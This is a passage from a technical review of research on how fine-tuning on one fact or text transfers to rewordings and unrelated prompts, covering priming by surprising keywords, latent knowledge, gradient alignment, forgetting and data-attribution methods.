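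This doesn't carry over directly to the Kestrel Bridge, since a model can't infer the bridge's designer from other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li report the closest result for rewordings. Their models answered questions well when the hidden states encoded a person's employer as soon as the model had read the name. One could turn this into a forecast by training a model on statements, probing its hidden states at the names, and only then training it on questions about other people.

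### How surprising the answer is

Learning a fact can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this "priming" in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. In one of their examples, a model learned from a fanciful text that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. Afterwards it suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

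They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of a language model, 110 for each of twelve keywords, and trained a model on each text separately. The text took one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 steps of ordinary fine-tuning or continued pre-training. The priming score is

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}\right]$$

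where the prompts share the keyword's theme but have nothing to do with the text. For a single prompt, the logarithm of this score is the log-likelihood gain, so priming is simply transfer to the wrong targets.

The probability the model gave to the keyword in the text before training predicted priming better than seven other measures, including the text's length and overall loss. Learning the text caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little otherwise. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. All 110 texts for a keyword were tested with the same prompts, so the result doesn't just reflect rare words having more room to become likely.

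Sun and colleagues also tested whether surprise causes priming. They rewrote the 48 texts with the most priming so that related words led up to the keyword. For example, one rewritten text describes a banana as a bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. The rewriting made the keyword less surprising and reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, although the models still learned the original claim. It changed other features of the texts too, but the experiment is still better causal evidence than most studies of gradient alignment provide.

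The size of the first gradient step can't explain the threshold, because the residual for the correct word, $-(1-p)$, is almost the same at a probability of 1 in 1,000 (−0.999) as at 1 in 100,000 (−0.99999). The total change over training depends much more on the starting probability. Raising the probability to one half increases the log-likelihood by 1.6 if it starts at 1 in 10, and by 10.8 if it starts at 1 in 100,000. Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation and found that memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They say the mechanism is still unknown.

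The keyword's probability is a limited predictor of cross-phrasing transfer because it depends only on the source, and so gives the same prediction for every target. It can't explain why priming was much weaker on prompts about a different theme, whereas gradient alignment could in principle distinguish these from prompts on the same theme. The keyword's probability would also help little in comparing invented facts, since nearly all their answers start out very unlikely.

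Whether a model sometimes gives the target's correct answer before fine-tuning can also help predict transfer. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to give the identifiers of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. The model initially got 379 terms outside the training data wrong, and it later got 22 of them right. Before fine-tuning, its answers had been sampled with a high degree of randomness to see whether the correct identifier ever came up. Terms whose identifier had come up became correct at about 14 times the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 13.67).

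These are again new facts rather than rewordings, and there were only 22 successes. But the result suggests that some apparent transfer may come from facts the model already partly knew. This is another reason, when using real facts, to record the target answer's probability before training and to subtract each target's average gain.

### Gradient alignment between corpora

In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) found no clear relationship between gradient alignment and a training outcome. They studied how often to repeat a small, valuable dataset during pre-training. In one experiment, they mixed 100 million tokens of text derived from Wikipedia with general web text. A model with 35 million parameters did best with 48 repetitions, but one with 50 million did best with 32, so using 48 for the larger model raised its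 loss.

They repeated this with twelve versions of the web text, which differed in how closely they resembled the Wikipedia text or in the names they used for the same people and things, to test whether gradient alignment between the two corpora predicted the increase in loss. A rise of one standard deviation in alignment was associated with an increase in loss that was only 0.001 nat larger (95% interval −0.002 to 0.005; a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

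This is a weak null result, because there was little variation to predict. The loss increase was between 0.032 and 0.042 nat for all twelve versions. Alignment spanned about 2.4 standard deviations, so an effect at the top of the interval would produce a difference of 0.012 nat, more than the whole observed range. Word overlap and duplication also explained 77% of the variation in alignment, so their effects are hard to separate from that of alignment with only twelve corpora.

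Even a precise null result would provide little evidence about pairs of phrasings. The first-order estimate predicts how a step on the web text changes the loss on the Wikipedia text, not how much worse 48 repetitions are than 32. That difference depends on two long training runs and on overfitting. A corpus gradient also averages over very many facts, so it would not show any alignment between two statements about Orla Venn.

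When Wang and Kanamori measured alignment at other saved checkpoints, the values shifted and some became negative. Sampling noise also affected the measurements. Two independent samples of the same Wikipedia text had an alignment of 0.06 when each was a single small batch and 0.87 when each combined 128 such batches. The checkpoint also matters when comparing phrasings, but the sampling noise doesn't, because an experimenter can compute the gradient of the exact sentence.

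### Several measures on the same pairs

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, did compare word overlap, representations and gradients on the same pairs, but for forgetting. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on each of 85 tasks and measured how much its loss rose on examples from its pre-training data. None of the measures was much use:

| Measure of similarity between task and example | Correlation with forgetting |
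|---|---|
| Word overlap | −0.049 |
| Text representations | 0.021 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.061 |
| Inner product of the example's gradient and the actual weight change | −0.003 |

The last row raises the most doubt about gradient alignment as a predictor. It uses the model's actual weight change instead of an estimate of the training direction, and it still fails. However, the model had already been trained on the examples it was forgetting, so changes in their loss may depend more on curvature than on the first-order term. The loss on an invented fact, by contrast, starts high and can fall a lot.

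Past outcomes predicted forgetting much better than any of these similarities. The product of one number per task and one number per example explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. For a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on just 30 examples and predicted the rest from the patterns of earlier tasks. In one setting, these predictions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing. A similar baseline for rewordings would be to train the model on a few facts, record which phrasings improve, and predict that the same phrasings will improve for the next fact. Gradient alignment is worth computing only if it predicts better than this baseline.

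Gradient methods often rank training examples differently from methods that need less compute, such as those based on hidden states. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type, such as two gradient methods. Between types, only word overlap and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The study did not test which method's rankings are correct.

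The closest evidence on whether hidden states or gradients predict transfer better is mixed. Hidden states predicted how strongly an edit would disturb other facts better than gradients did in Baser and colleagues' experiments, but gradients tracked the loss on a target task better in Nayak and colleagues'. Word overlap, including BM25, is a strong baseline for finding statements of a fact. In *User as Engram*, shared final words largely determined which paraphrases worked, though the test covered only four facts. Training can also improve representations, as in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), which trains a text encoder to estimate the influence of training examples.

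Word overlap and gradient alignment should differ most on reversals, which restate a fact in the opposite order. Word overlap would predict good transfer, while gradient alignment would probably predict almost none. But knowing that a sentence is a reversal would be enough to make the same prediction as gradient alignment. A harder test would use only paraphrases that keep the original order and compare how well each measure identifies the ones the model fails to learn.
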